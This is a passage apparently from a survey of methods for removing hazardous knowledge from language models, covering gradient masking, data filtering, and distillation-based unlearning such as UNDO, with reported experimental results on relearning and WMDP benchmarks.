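With masking, the developer knows where the knowledge is stored because the training rule put it there, whereas a search after training has to infer the location from the model's behaviour, which backups, rewordings and overrides make difficult. SGTM also trains the permanent weights without the removable ones throughout training, so the model doesn't come to depend on weights the developer will delete. Training on labelled biology data can't create a backup in the permanent weights either. Deleting the removable weights then removes the stored knowledge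 instead of cancelling its effect.

The protection is weakest for unlabelled texts. Absorption helps, but only if the removable weights are active when the model trains on these texts. REX switches its new experts off for all general data, so any hazardous passage there would train the old experts, much as in DEMix. Even SGTM lets unlabelled texts change every weight, and a small leak could matter if a large model learns a lot from a few documents.

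Related knowledge is harder to deal with, because it isn't mislabelled. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology contains much of what a person would need to know to make a biological weapon. Masking only weapons-related texts might leave a model that can work out the rest, but masking all of biology would make the public version useless to biologists. Filtering has the same problem. Shilov and colleagues also expect that their models, like filtered ones, could use dangerous information pasted into the prompt. In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a commenter asked whether GRAM will still be useful once models can keep learning and derive the missing knowledge for themselves. None of these experiments tests whether a model can derive that knowledge, since the smaller models can't do such reasoning and WMDP mostly measures what a model already knows.

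Masking also requires a developer to choose what to isolate before or during training. *LACUNA*, which argues for precise unlearning, concedes that ordinary dense models may not always store memories in one place. It suggests confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the beginning.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

A more basic objection is that a capability may not be a separable unit. Training keeps whatever weights help the model predict text, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. There may be no part of the network that supports only what people call one capability, in which case removing it thoroughly means rebuilding much of the network.

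In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated what a model does from what it stores. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the first model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same result when the ability to remove was multiplication and division and the ability to keep was addition and subtraction.

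A model can therefore match perfect unlearning in its outputs and still relearn the ability quickly. This fits the view that capabilities are spread through the network, but it doesn't prove it. Korean would have come back just as quickly if it had been stored in one compact set of weights that the copying left unchanged. The result doesn't rule out masking either, because masking changes how the network organizes itself during training and doesn't depend on how ordinary training organizes it.

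Lee, Foote and colleagues use the finding to remove abilities without locating them. They first suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh model to copy the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The fresh model learns the suppressed model's outward behaviour but never had the weights behind the hidden ability. In both the Korean and the arithmetic tests, the distilled models relearned far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning step had gone badly, as with RMU, which left the arithmetic model with only 62 percent accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep.

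Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

A method called UNDO damages a model's weights by an amount set by two parameters, α and β. With α at 0, the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1, random weights replace them. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of an undamaged copy until it recovers. Higher values of α made abilities harder to relearn, but the model needed more training to recover. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Because UNDO damages the whole network, it doesn't depend on where the ability was located.

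UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it made the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP harder to relearn than unlearning alone did, under seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so for them UNDO would mainly add the cost of unlearning first.
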